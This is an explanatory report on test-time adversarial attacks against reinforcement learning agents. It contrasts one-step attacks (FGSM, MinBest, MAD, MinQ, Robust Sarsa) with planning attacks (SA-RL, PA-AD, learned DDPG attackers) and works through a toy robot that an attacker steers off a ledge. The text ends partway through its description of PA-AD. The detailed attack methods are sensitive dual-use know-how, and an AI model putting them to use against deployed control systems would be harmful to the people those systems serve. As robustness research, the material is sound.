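# One-step and planning adversaries in sequential decision-making

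## Sequential decisions and what an attacker can change

An adversarial attack is a deliberate disturbance that makes a machine-learning system produce a wrong output, often through a change to its input too small for a person to notice. The first targets were classifiers, which label one input at a time, such as a photograph or an email. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, trace the extension to agents back to work from 2017 on deep Q-networks, a type of agent best known for playing Atari games. The agent under attack, called the victim, acts over many steps, so its attacker has a choice that a classifier's attacker does not. In a one-step, or myopic, attack, the attacker picks each disturbance for its immediate effect. In a planning, or strategic, attack, the attacker plans the disturbances together, so that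 an early one brings the victim to a place where a later one does more harm.

### The decision process

The usual model of acting over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* presents it as a loop. At each step the agent receives the environment's current state and chooses an action. One step later the environment returns a numerical reward and a new state. The probabilities of the possible next states depend only on the present state and action, which is the Markov property. This property is best read as a requirement that the state contain everything about the past that matters for the future. A car's position alone would not be enough, because where the car goes next also depends on its speed.

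The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A good policy earns a large total reward, which can require giving up some immediate reward. The chapter's example is a battery-powered robot that collects empty cans. Searching brings in more cans than waiting for people to hand them over, but it drains the battery, and if the battery dies, somebody has to rescue the robot, which gives a reward of −3. When the battery is low, searching may be a poor decision even if it finds a can on this step.

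In symbols, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that move, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy π picks a in s. An episode is one run of the process from start to finish. Its return G is the sum of the rewards, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite when an episode has no natural end.

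Two further quantities do most of the work in the study of attacks. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a first, whatever the policy would have picked, and follows the policy afterwards. The Bellman equations tie the two together:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

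The second line splits the value of an action into its immediate reward and the discounted value of the state it leads to. The difference between Q for the right action and Q for a wrong one is therefore the full loss from a single mistake, including later consequences, provided that the policy runs undisturbed from then on, which is not the case if the attack continues.

Many agents receive only an observation of the state, such as a camera image or a set of joint angles, and the policy takes that observation as its input.

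### Why an agent's errors do not stand alone

Mislabeling one photograph does not change which photograph a classifier sees next, but an agent that takes a wrong turn ends up on a different street.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how mistakes can compound in imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's recorded decisions. Suppose the program errs with probability p on the states the expert visits, and the task lasts T steps. If each mistake affected only its own step, the program would make about pT mistakes. But its first mistake may take it to a state absent from the recordings, and it may then err at every remaining step. A mistake at step one can affect all T steps, a mistake at step two can affect T − 1, and so on, which is why the bound on expected mistakes is T²p.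 With p = 0.001 and T = 100, the expected number of mistakes can rise from 0.1 to as many as 10. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the same feedback loop, in which unfamiliar states make the policy less accurate and its mistakes lead to even less familiar states.

The quadratic figure is a worst case, and a second result from Ross and colleagues shows what it depends on. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the task if the expert takes over straight afterwards, and measure p on the states that the copy itself visits. The extra cost is then at most uTp. If the expert could recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. A long task therefore becomes dangerous when it contains states in which one mistake adds a lot to the cost, not merely because it is long.

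*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) reports that when actions are discrete, such as chess moves or words, errors compound at most polynomially in T, and a suitable training objective can sometimes remove the compounding altogether. For continuous actions, as in robot control, the paper proves that a smooth, deterministic policy's error in execution can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with T, even in systems where disturbances die away by themselves.

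These results all concern accidental errors. An attacker causes errors on purpose and can choose where they occur, so the numerical bounds do not apply to attacks, though the mechanism behind them does. That mechanism also affects how one should measure an attack. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an attack's effect on an agent may take several steps to appear. The number of wrong actions an attack causes is therefore a poor measure of its harm, and the victim's return over whole episodes is a better one.

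### What the attacker can alter

*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Peng and colleagues, 2019) sorts attacks by the part of the decision process they disturb. An attacker can alter observations, for instance with malicious code in the software that processes a camera's images. An attacker can alter actions by tampering with the signal between a control centre and a robot's motors, so that the robot does something other than what its policy chose. An attacker can also change the environment, such as the road surface under a car or the distribution of mass in a robot's body.

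In games, an attacker can also act through the victim's opponent. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Policies* that an attacker usually can't edit another agent's observations directly, but can influence them by playing against it. In contests between simulated humanoid robots, they trained opponents that reliably beat strong victims with movements that looked random and uncoordinated. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023) considers both an attacker that perturbs the victim's input directly in a single-agent task and one that shapes that input through the opponent's behaviour in a two-player game.

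These routes differ in how they affect later states. Schott and colleagues note that a change to the environment's dynamics alters the next state directly, so even a single-step change affects everything that follows. A false observation leaves the true state unchanged and affects later states only if it changes the victim's decision. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) model this as a modified MDP in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. An adversary ν replaces the state s with a false one, ν(s). The victim then acts according to π(a | ν(s)), while the environment's next state depends on the true s and the victim's action.

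An attacker free to show the victim anything at all would make the problem trivial, so Zhang and colleagues confine ν(s) to a set B(s) of permitted perturbations. Usually this set holds every observation within a distance ε of the true one:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the true observation, x′ is the altered one, and ε is the perturbation budget. A common choice of distance is the largest change to any single component, in which case no pixel or sensor reading may change by more than ε. The budget applies to each step separately, so the attacker can change every observation by up to ε unless another rule limits the number of steps attacked. An attack through an opponent has no comparable ε because the rules of the game set the limits, and a result from one setting has no exact counterpart in the other.

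### When the attack happens and what the attacker knows

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates attacks on a system in training from attacks on a deployed one. Training-time attacks, or poisoning, corrupt what the system learns from. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how an attacker may use poisoning to make an agent learn a policy of the attacker's choosing. Tampering with rewards is also a training-time attack, because an agent normally uses its reward function only while it learns. Test-time attacks begin after learning has ended. From here on, this report considers only test-time attacks, in which the victim's policy stays fixed unless a defender retrains it.

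Attackers also differ in their access to the system. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of it, including the policy network's structure and weights. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of it and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. NIST calls everything in between gray-box, such as an attacker who knows the network's structure but not its weights. Few real attackers have white-box access, but according to NIST, the white-box setting is used to test a system against the worst case.

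White-box access lets the attacker compute directly which small change to the input moves the output most. Without it the attacker has to work around the gap, and each workaround has its own price:

- The attacker can build a surrogate, a stand-in for the victim's policy, attack that, and hope that the same perturbations transfer. Training a surrogate from scratch requires the victim's original training environment. Training one by imitation requires recordings of the victim's behaviour or permission to query it.
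- The attacker can nudge each component of the input up and down and watch the output. Xiao and colleagues put the cost at 2n queries for an input with n components. For a single image of 84 by 84 pixels that comes to 14,112 queries, far too many for an attack on a moving target, and they propose sampling methods to reduce the number.

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that every method tested on games with discrete actions reduced the victim's reward under white-box access, but that black-box attacks were harder.

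An attacker's level of access to the victim's network does not determine whether it plans. An attacker who has every weight may still look only one step ahead, and one who has none can plan by training a second agent to do the attacking, which requires only interaction with the victim. The field's terminology can obscure which attacks plan. Xiao and colleagues call an attack "sequential" when it computes a perturbation from a few frames and reuses it on later ones, which saves computing time but involves no planning. They classify as "independent" an attack whose perturbations come from a network trained to minimise the victim's entire discounted return. That attack does plan because of its objective, regardless of how many frames go into each perturbation.

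### The junction example

A toy case can be worked out by hand. A delivery robot moves between two places, a junction at J and a ledge at K. Without interference, the robot stays at J and earns a reward of 1 on every step. From K, it returns to J, which also earns 1. The attacker alters the robot's observations, and the budget ε is just large enough to cause certain wrong actions in each place. The attacker may do nothing on any step.

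| Place | Action | Who brings it about | Reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | stay | victim's own policy | 1 | remains at J |
| J | stall | attacker | 0 | remains at J |
| J | turn | attacker | 1 | moves to K |
| K | return | victim's own policy | 1 | moves to J |
| K | fall | attacker | −10 | episode ends |

Take γ = 0.9 and no attack. From J the victim earns 1 and is at J again, so the Bellman equation reads

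V(J) = 1 + 0.9 × V(J)

which gives 0.1 × V(J) = 1, and so V(J) = 10. From K it earns 1 and moves to J:

V(K) = 1 + 0.9 × V(J) = 1 + 9 = 10

Without an attacker, the two places are worth exactly the same.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

Even if planning attacks lower a victim's return more than one-step attacks do, showing that they are also harder to defend against requires separate evidence.

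The first claim compares two attacks on one fixed policy. Part of it is true by definition, because a planner can always use the one-step attacker's perturbations. With equal budgets and access, the best planning attack therefore does at least as much damage. How much more it does is an open question that experiments can answer.

The second claim is about what a defender can still achieve with a policy chosen with the attack in mind. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, which turns out to be harder than evaluating a fixed victim. They prove that repeatedly applying a Bellman equation converges to a fixed victim's value under the strongest attack, but that a defender may have no policy that is best in every state.

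If no observation within ε of the true one can change a victim's action in any state, an attacker who can only alter observations within that limit cannot reduce the victim's reward, whether or not the attacker plans ahead. An attack that heavily damages an unprepared victim may therefore have no effect on a prepared one.

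## Attacks that consider one step at a time

A one-step attacker may well attack on every step of an episode. What it leaves out, each time it chooses a disturbance, is its own later attacks. Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wrote this down as an optimisation problem for an attacker who alters the victim's actions. At step t the attacker looks for the change δ, within its budget, that minimises

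R(sₜ, aₜ + δ) + R(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + R(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + …

The attack changes only the first action. The later rewards are those the victim would earn by following its own policy from the resulting state. A one-step attacker can therefore take all later rewards into account, but only by assuming that it never attacks again.

In a one-step attack on observations, an attacker who knew the victim's action values Q exactly would search the observations within ε of the true one and show the victim the one that leads it to take the action with the lowest Q(s, a) in the true state s. If the attack then stops, no other observation within ε would reduce the victim's expected return more. Attackers rarely know Q exactly, and published methods differ mainly in what they use instead.

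### From a gradient to a perturbation

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) introduced the first test-time attack of this kind on trained policies in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which came from work on image classifiers. A gradient lists how fast an output changes as each component of the input rises. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of three inputs, with weights 3, −1 and 0.5, and the attacker may move each input by at most 0.01. The attacker raises the output most by raising the first and third inputs by 0.01 and lowering the second by 0.01, which adds 0.01 × (3 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.045. Each input contributes little, but the policies that Huang and colleagues attacked took in four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 inputs, so the contributions can add up to a large change.

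A neural network is not a weighted sum, but over short distances it often behaves much like one. So the attacker chooses a loss J that grows as the victim does worse, computes its gradient at the true observation x, and shows the victim

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x))

Huang and colleagues used the loss J(x) = −log π(a⁺ | x), where a⁺ is the policy's most probable action on the true observation. Raising this loss lowers the probability of a⁺. Later work calls the attack MinBest. It needs no information about rewards because it assumes that a⁺ is the right action.

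A victim that uses a deep Q-network always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so a tiny change to the input usually doesn't change the action and the gradient is zero. To get a useful gradient, Huang and colleagues converted the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, which gives larger values larger probabilities. They used the softmax only to compute the perturbation, and the victim still chose actions as before.

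They tested the attack on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and three training algorithms. For each combination they trained five policies, kept up to three of the best, and averaged the return over ten episodes. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, changing each pixel by at most ε = 0.001 often cut the return by half or more. Neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart, so converting the altered image to 8 bits would erase the change. Policies trained as deep Q-networks were more vulnerable than the others. When the attackers could instead change a few pixels by a lot, the best perturbation in one Pong position added a fake ball below the real one.

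Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces FGSM's single step with several smaller ones, recomputing the gradient each time and moving the result back within the budget if it exceeds it. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) applies PGD to policies for remote surgery, computing a new perturbation for each observation while the robot operates.

### Choosing which mistake to cause

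An attack on an image classifier usually succeeds if it causes any wrong label, but some of an agent's wrong actions reduce its return more than others. MinBest ignores this difference. Suppose a victim chooses between three actions with Q-values of 10, 9 and −5. MinBest may only move it from the first action to the second, which lowers its expected return by 1, when the third would have lowered it by 15.

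Maximal action difference (MAD), an attack from Zhang and colleagues, has the same weakness. It looks for the observation that moves the victim's whole distribution over actions as far as possible from the original. A robot's policy often outputs a mean action with some random spread around it. For such a policy, MAD maximises the squared distance between the old and new means, giving more weight to shifts where the spread is small. This distance is zero, its minimum, at the true observation, so the gradient there is also zero and gives no direction. Zhang and colleagues therefore add random noise to the gradient steps.

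They derived MAD from a theorem that the victim's loss under the strongest attack is at most a constant times the largest change in its action distribution. If the budget permits only small changes in behaviour, the loss must be small. But a large change need not cause a large loss, since a robot that passes an obstacle on the left instead of the right may lose nothing. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object to attacks that aim to change behaviour, because an agent can often do about as well with another action. MAD is still a standard point of comparison. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it alongside attacks that follow the victim's estimates of reward or safety cost.

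Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, brought the cost of the mistake into the objective. They defined the worst action in a state as the one with the lowest Q and raised its probability directly. For a victim with discrete actions, their attack works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of −log π(a⁻ | x), where a⁻ is the worst action, and move against it.
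2. Try several random step lengths in that direction.
3. For each one, find the action that the victim would take and look up its Q in the true state.
4. Show the victim the observation whose action has the lowest Q.

The last two steps let the attacker check a perturbation before using it, which the attack of Huang and colleagues did not do. Pattanaik and colleagues compared the two attacks on cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and mountain car, where it drives a weak car up a hill. Observations in both tasks consist of only a few numbers, so the vulnerability was not limited to images. Their attack did more damage than the older one in both tasks. Even random noise, sampled repeatedly and checked against Q, beat the older attack, which suggests that the check accounted for much of the improvement.

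Attacks that minimise Q are called MinQ. When actions are continuous, as with motor forces, the attacker can't search a list of actions, but many such agents come with a critic, a second network that estimates Q during training. The attacker multiplies the gradient of Q with respect to the action by the gradient of the action with respect to the observation. Zhang and colleagues found that the original formula mistakenly evaluated Q in the false state x′, as well as using the action the agent chooses there. The agent is still in the true state s, so the attack should minimise Q(s, π(x′)). The corrected attack was more successful.

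MinQ needs an accurate estimate of Q to work well, but some common training algorithms, such as PPO, estimate only V. An attacker can look for the false observation with the lowest V, but a low V only means that the state shown would be a bad one to be in, and the victim isn't in that state. Zhang and colleagues developed the Robust Sarsa attack to address this problem. The attacker records the undisturbed victim and trains its own Q so that, along the recordings, Q(s, a) comes close to r + γQ(s′, a′). It adds a penalty if Q changes sharply when the action changes slightly, since a jagged estimate gives misleading gradients. The attacker then runs MinQ on this new estimate.

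The improvement can be large. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, a PPO victim averaged a return of about 4,620 over 50 episodes without an attack. Minimising V reduced the average to 4,589 and MAD reduced it to 4,469, but Robust Sarsa reduced it to 914 with the same budget. A tester who had tried only the first two attacks would have judged this victim nearly immune.

### The future that Q assumes

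*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a current form of MinQ and describes its perturbations as having long-term impact. Q does include every later reward, but only under the assumption that nobody disturbs the victim from the next step on. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make this assumption explicit, saying that such attacks treat the attacked victim's action values as roughly equal to the unattacked victim's. They call it pessimistic, since the attacker in effect expects its own interference to achieve very little.

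The junction example shows what this does to the attacker's choice. Without an attack, V(J) = V(K) = 10. At J, the three possible actions are worth

Q(J, stay) = 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10

Q(J, stall) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

Q(J, turn) = 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10

MinQ makes the robot stall. The robot is then still at J, so the calculation gives the same result and the robot stalls again. It earns 0 on every step, so its return falls from 10 to 0. Each time, the attacker's Q puts the value of stalling at 9 because it estimates the return without further attacks, but the true value under this attack is 0.

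An attack that targets only immediate reward behaves the same way, because the reward is 0 for stalling and 1 for turning. Considering long-run reward therefore doesn't help the attacker in this case.

| Attack | What it compares at J | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | stall 0, turn 1 | stalls forever |
| MinQ with exact Q | stall 9, turn 10 | stalls forever |
| MinBest or MAD | both replace "stay" completely | stalls or turns, depending on the network |

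Neither of the first two attacks ever takes the robot to K. If an episode began at K, MinQ would compare Q(K, fall) = −10 with Q(K, return) = 10 and immediately make the robot fall off the ledge. From J, however, K looks harmless because its value of 10 assumes that the robot will return safely. An attacker that planned to turn the robot and then make it fall would reduce the return from J to 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8.

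Nothing in MinBest or MAD favors one mistake over the other at J. If turning happens to be easier to cause, they will send the robot to K, where the only available mistake is to fall. They would then, by luck, do more damage than MinQ.

At J, the undisturbed values of staying and turning are at least equal. In other cases, a one-step attack steers the victim away from the place where the attack could do the most harm. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) prove in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* that each of the main one-step objectives can miss the strongest attack in some decision processes. In a numerical example without discounting, a victim first chooses between a safe route worth 5 and a risky route that leads to a second choice, between 10 and 0. Undisturbed, it takes the risky route with probability 0.7 and then picks the 10 with probability 0.9, so the risky route is worth 9.

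Now let the attacker shift the first choice by up to 0.2 and the second by up to 0.6. Under attack, the victim picks the 10 with probability only 0.3, and the risky route is worth 3, less than the safe one. The attacker should want the victim to take it. But MinBest and MinQ both go by the undisturbed value of 9 and push the victim towards safety:

- Pushed towards the safe route, the victim earns 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.
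- Pushed towards the risky route, it would earn 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.2.

Qiaoben and colleagues give a similar example on a grid, where the path to the worst square begins with the same move as the path to the goal. An attack that always interferes with the victim's preferred move keeps the victim away from both. These examples show that one-step attacks can fail in this way, but not how often they do in realistic tasks.

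The ordinary Bellman equation values the next state by the action that the victim would choose there. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) correct Q by replacing that action with the most harmful one within the attacker's reach, at the next step and every later one. Minimising the corrected Q is a planning attack, even though the attacker still computes one perturbation at a time. In their tests of attacks on actions, one victim controlling a simulated four-legged robot scored 5,548 without an attack, 3,435 under ordinary MinQ and 719 under the corrected version.

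### Why one-step attacks remain in use

Attackers consider one step at a time mainly because it takes less computation. FGSM needs one gradient per observation, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the victim's network. In Atari experiments, Sun and colleagues used one gradient step for MinBest and ten for MinQ and MAD. Their learned attackers trained on 5 million frames of play against each deep Q-network victim and 10 million against victims trained with another algorithm. Lee and colleagues chose gradient methods over training a second agent to reduce computation, especially for attacks computed as the victim acts, against victims with many continuous actions.

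MinBest and MAD also need no model of the environment, so the attacker doesn't have to know what happens after a wrong action, what the rewards are, or what the task is. The attacker needs either the victim's weights or a surrogate policy whose perturbations also work on the victim. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations computed on a separately trained policy still reduced the victim's return, but by less than perturbations computed on the victim itself. The reduction was smaller still when the other policy had been trained with a different algorithm from the victim's.

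These advantages weaken as an attack depends more on Q. MinQ needs a critic. Robust Sarsa needs recordings and its own training run, and its strength varies with the settings. For their experiments on simulated robots, Sun and colleagues trained 30 value functions and reported the most damaging result. Training a value function is still simpler than learning an attack, because the attacker only has to evaluate a fixed policy from its recorded behaviour.

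Planning attacks can use the same gradient step. In the method of Sun and colleagues, a trained component sets the direction in which to push the victim's choice of action at each time step, and FGSM computes the change to the observation that pushes it that way.

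## Attacks that plan over the whole episode

A planning attacker has to judge each state by what it can do to the victim from there. In the junction example, the ledge at K is worth 10 to an undisturbed robot and −10 to one whose attacker will make it fall. The attacker at J has to use the value −10, which depends on the attack it is still working out. An ordinary agent has the same problem, since the value of a state depends on how well the agent will act later, so the methods that train agents can also find planned attacks.

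### The attacker's own decision process

Zhang and colleagues prove that finding the strongest attack on a fixed victim amounts to finding the best policy in an ordinary MDP, with the attacker as the agent:

- The state is the true state s of the environment.
- The attacker's action is the false observation ŝ that it shows the victim, chosen from the permitted set B(s).
- The attacker's reward is minus the victim's reward.
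- The next state depends on how the victim reacts to ŝ:

P̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) P(s′ | s, a)

The victim appears only inside this formula, and the attacker treats it as part of the environment. This works because the victim's policy is fixed and depends only on the current observation. If the victim remembered earlier observations, it could react differently to the same ŝ at different times, and the attacker's state would have to include the victim's memory.

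The proof keeps the attacker within its budget by penalizing every observation outside B(s) heavily enough that the attacker's best policy never uses one.

Known results about MDPs now apply to attacks. In a finite problem, there is a deterministic attack that depends only on the current state and is strongest from every starting state. The attacker can therefore plan by choosing a rule that assigns a false observation to each state, rather than by scripting disturbances for steps one to T.

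### The Bellman equation under attack

Write Ṽ(s) for the victim's value when the strongest attack is running. Zhang and colleagues show that it satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)]

The attacker picks the observation that minimises the victim's immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. This value, Ṽ(s′), assumes that the attack continues. MinQ minimises the same sum but replaces Ṽ(s′) with V(s′), the value of the next state without an attack.

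Ṽ appears on both sides of the equation, so the attacker can't read it off directly. It can start from any guess, compute the right-hand side for every state, use the results as the next guess, and repeat. Zhang and colleagues prove that this update is a contraction, meaning that if two guesses differ by at most D in any state, they differ by at most γD after one update. The rewards and the available observations are the same for both guesses, so only the discounted values of the next states can differ, and taking a minimum can't increase that difference.

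One of the two guesses can be Ṽ, which the update leaves unchanged, so each round multiplies the other guess's error by at most γ. At γ = 0.9, the error falls below 1% of its original size within 44 rounds. The contraction also guarantees that the equation has only one solution and that the procedure converges to it from any starting guess.

Nie and colleagues prove the same property for attacks on actions. The procedure is practical only for small problems, because it must visit every state and try every permitted observation there, and it requires the probabilities of all the next states.

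### Solving the junction example

Policy iteration, another standard way to solve an MDP, makes it easy to see how one-step and planned attacks are related. The attacker alternates between two steps. It computes the victim's value in each state under the current attack, then revises the attack by choosing, in each state, the mistake that minimises the victim's reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

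If we start with no attack, J and K are both worth 10. The first revision then produces the same choices as MinQ, stalling the robot at J and making it fall at K.

Now evaluate that attack. A robot that stalls forever earns nothing, so V(J) = 0, and a robot at K falls at once, so V(K) = −10. With these values, the comparison at J changes:

Q(J, stay) = 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1

Q(J, stall) = 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0

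Q(J, turn) = 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8

The attacker switches from stalling to turning. Another evaluation gives V(J) = −8 and V(K) = −10, and with those values no further change helps.

| Round | Values of J and K | Stay | Stall | Turn | Return | Fall | Attack chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 and 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 | −10 | stall at J, fall at K |
| 2 | 0 and −10 | 1 | 0 | −8 | 1 | −10 | turn at J, fall at K |
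| 3 | −8 and −10 | −6.2 | −7.2 | −8 | −6.2 | −10 | no change |

A one-step attack guided by exact Q-values is the first round of this procedure. In policy iteration no round can raise the victim's value in any state, so the attack is never worse for the attacker than leaving the victim alone. But the attacker stops after that round, so although it has chosen to make the robot fall at K, it never uses that choice to reconsider what to do at J.

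The two disturbances do harm only as a pair. If the attacker turns the robot at J and then leaves it alone at K, the robot returns and its value is still 10. The attacker also has to accept a small loss at J, because the robot earns 1 for turning and would have earned 0 for stalling.

The planning gap is the victim's return under a one-step attack minus its return under a planned one. For the attack guided by Q, the gap is 0 − (−8) = 8 from J, and zero from K, where both attackers make the robot fall. The gap at J depends on the discount factor γ, because turning gives the robot a return of 1 − 10γ. This is below 0 whenever γ is greater than 0.1, so even an attacker that discounts the future heavily should turn the robot.

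### When an attack can fail or time is short

*Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) considers an attacker whose disturbances can fail, unlike those in the example. It describes a self-driving car as a set of modes, such as lane keeping, passing, decelerating, parking and stopped, each of which relies on its own sensors and learned models. In each mode the attacker has a known probability of forcing the action it wants. If it fails, the car does what it would have done anyway. The attacker wants the car to stop as soon as possible, so its reward is 1 in the stopped state and 0 elsewhere, with discounting to favour an early stop.

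The best attack on a car that is keeping its lane depends on what happens in other modes. In one configuration, it depends entirely on how the chance of forcing a stop from the decelerating mode compares with the chance of forcing one from the parking mode, even if lane keeping uses none of the sensors involved.

The junction example behaves in the same way. Suppose making the robot fall at K succeeds only with probability q, and the robot returns to J as usual after a failed attempt. By the Bellman equation, turning at J is better for the attacker than stalling only if q is above about 0.19. Better sensors at the ledge could lower q below that threshold and so change what the attacker does at the junction, even if the junction itself stays the same.

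Choi and colleagues note that if the attacker must reach its goal within a fixed number of steps, the best disturbance in a state also depends on how many steps remain. At J with one step left, the attacker should stall the robot, because there is no time for a fall. With two steps left, it should turn the robot instead. Standard methods still apply if the state includes the number of steps remaining.

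### Learning the attack by trial and error

When the victim sees camera images, there are too many states and permitted observations to list, and the attacker often doesn't know the environment's probabilities. The attacker can still train a second agent on the attacker's own decision process.

Russo and Proutiere worked out this approach in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2019). They describe earlier gradient attacks as a first-order approximation to the optimal attack, because those attacks rely on the behaviour of the undisturbed victim. An attacker who knows the environment and the victim's policy can solve the decision process exactly if it is small. An attacker who knows neither can learn an attack from the states and the victim's rewards alone.

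The main obstacle is that each of the attacker's actions is an entire observation. A deep Q-network needs one output for every possible action, which is infeasible when the actions are images. Russo and Proutiere instead used DDPG, a training algorithm for continuous actions whose policy network outputs a single action. In their attack, that action is a perturbation, and a fixed final layer scales it down to length ε if it is longer. Because ε appears only in that layer, they could train an attack at ε = 0.05 and test it at other values without retraining.

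They also derived an identity that shows how close the planned attack is to MinQ. For a victim that always takes the same action on a given observation,

attacker's Q(s, ŝ) = −Q̃(s, π(ŝ))

where Q̃ is the victim's action value while the attack continues. MinQ minimises the same expression with the undisturbed Q. The identity also saves work, because an attacker who can see the victim's actions needs to learn only how good each action is in each state, and there are usually far fewer actions than observations.

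In mountain car, where the victim loses one point per step until it gets the car up the hill, the average return was −103.4 without an attack and −134.6 under a gradient-based one-step attack. The learned attack lowered it to −163.2, and to −173.6 when Russo and Proutiere used the victim's gradient to choose some of the perturbations to try during training. They followed the gradient only part of the time because always following it would have reduced the method to an attack on the undisturbed policy's value.

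The Pong experiment used a version of the problem simplified by hand. Four numbers described the positions of the ball and the two paddles, and the attacker could change one of them by one pixel. After 500 training episodes, the victim's score was close to the lowest possible. This simplification requires someone who knows the game well enough to pick the right numbers, and many tasks have no such summary.

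### SA-RL

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained attackers on simulated robots directly, without reducing the observations to a few features. Later work calls their method SA-RL. It repeats the following loop:

1. The attacker's network receives the true state s and outputs a perturbation.
2. The algorithm adds the perturbation to s and clips the result so that it stays within ε.
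3. The victim sees the clipped observation and acts on it.
4. The environment returns the victim's reward r and the next state s′, and the attacker stores s, the perturbation, −r and s′.
5. After a batch of such steps, PPO or another standard training algorithm updates the attacker's network.

The attacker never needs the victim's weights or gradients. It only has to run the victim and see what happens.

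The planning comes from step 5. In the junction example, an attacker in training will sometimes turn the robot at J and then make it fall at K. The total return of such an episode is very low for the victim, so the update makes both perturbations more likely, even though the robot earned a reward for turning. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a formula for this kind of update when the attacker can also differentiate through the victim's network:

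gradient of the victim's value = E[R(τ) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | ν(sₜ))]

Here τ is an episode, R(τ) is its entire return, ν(sₜ) is the false observation at step t, and the gradient is with respect to the attacker's parameters. All perturbations in the episode share credit for R(τ). A one-step attack has no R(τ) term because it never measures what happens after its later perturbations.

The same mechanism makes training slow. Turning the robot has no apparent benefit until the attacker has also begun to make it fall. An attacker that picks at random among the three possibilities at J and the two at K has a one-in-six chance of choosing that pair on each visit. When each perturbation is a list of 111 sensor readings or thousands of pixels, useful combinations are much rarer.

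When training succeeds, the learned attack can cause a different kind of behaviour from a one-step attack. The Robust Sarsa attack made two simulated robots stop moving and collect a small positive reward. Zhang and colleagues' learned attack made the same robots run backwards, which earned them large negative rewards.

The 2021 paper also shows that planned attacks don't depend on flaws in neural networks. In its example, an agent on a small grid follows an exactly computed policy table. Without interference, it reaches the target and earns 1. The attacker can shift the agent's apparent position by one square in any of four directions. After training, the attacker makes the agent run into a trap repeatedly, losing 1 each time. The attack works because the table gives a move for the agent's apparent position that is wrong for its real one. On a six-by-six grid, Russo and Proutiere found that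 a one-step attack based on the worst action did less damage than the optimal attack.

Zhang and colleagues call their trained attacker "optimal", in quotation marks. The best policy in the attacker's MDP is provably the strongest attack, but PPO may not find that policy. The drop in a victim's return under a learned attack is therefore a lower bound on the damage an attacker can do.

### PA-AD

Sun and colleagues reduced the search by noticing that a false observation does damage only through the action the victim takes in response. Showing the victim ŝ instead of s replaces the action probabilities π(· | s) with π(· | ŝ), so two false images that lead to the same probabilities do the same damage. An Atari victim may take in thousands of pixel values, but it has at most 18 actions.

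PA-AD splits the attacker into two parts. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, takes the true state as input and outputs the direction in which to push the victim's action probabilities. An "actor", which involves no learning, then searches the observations within ε of the true state for one that pushes the probabilities as far as possible in that direction. The victim acts on that observation, and the director's reward is the negative of the victim's.

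The form of the director's instruction depends on the victim:

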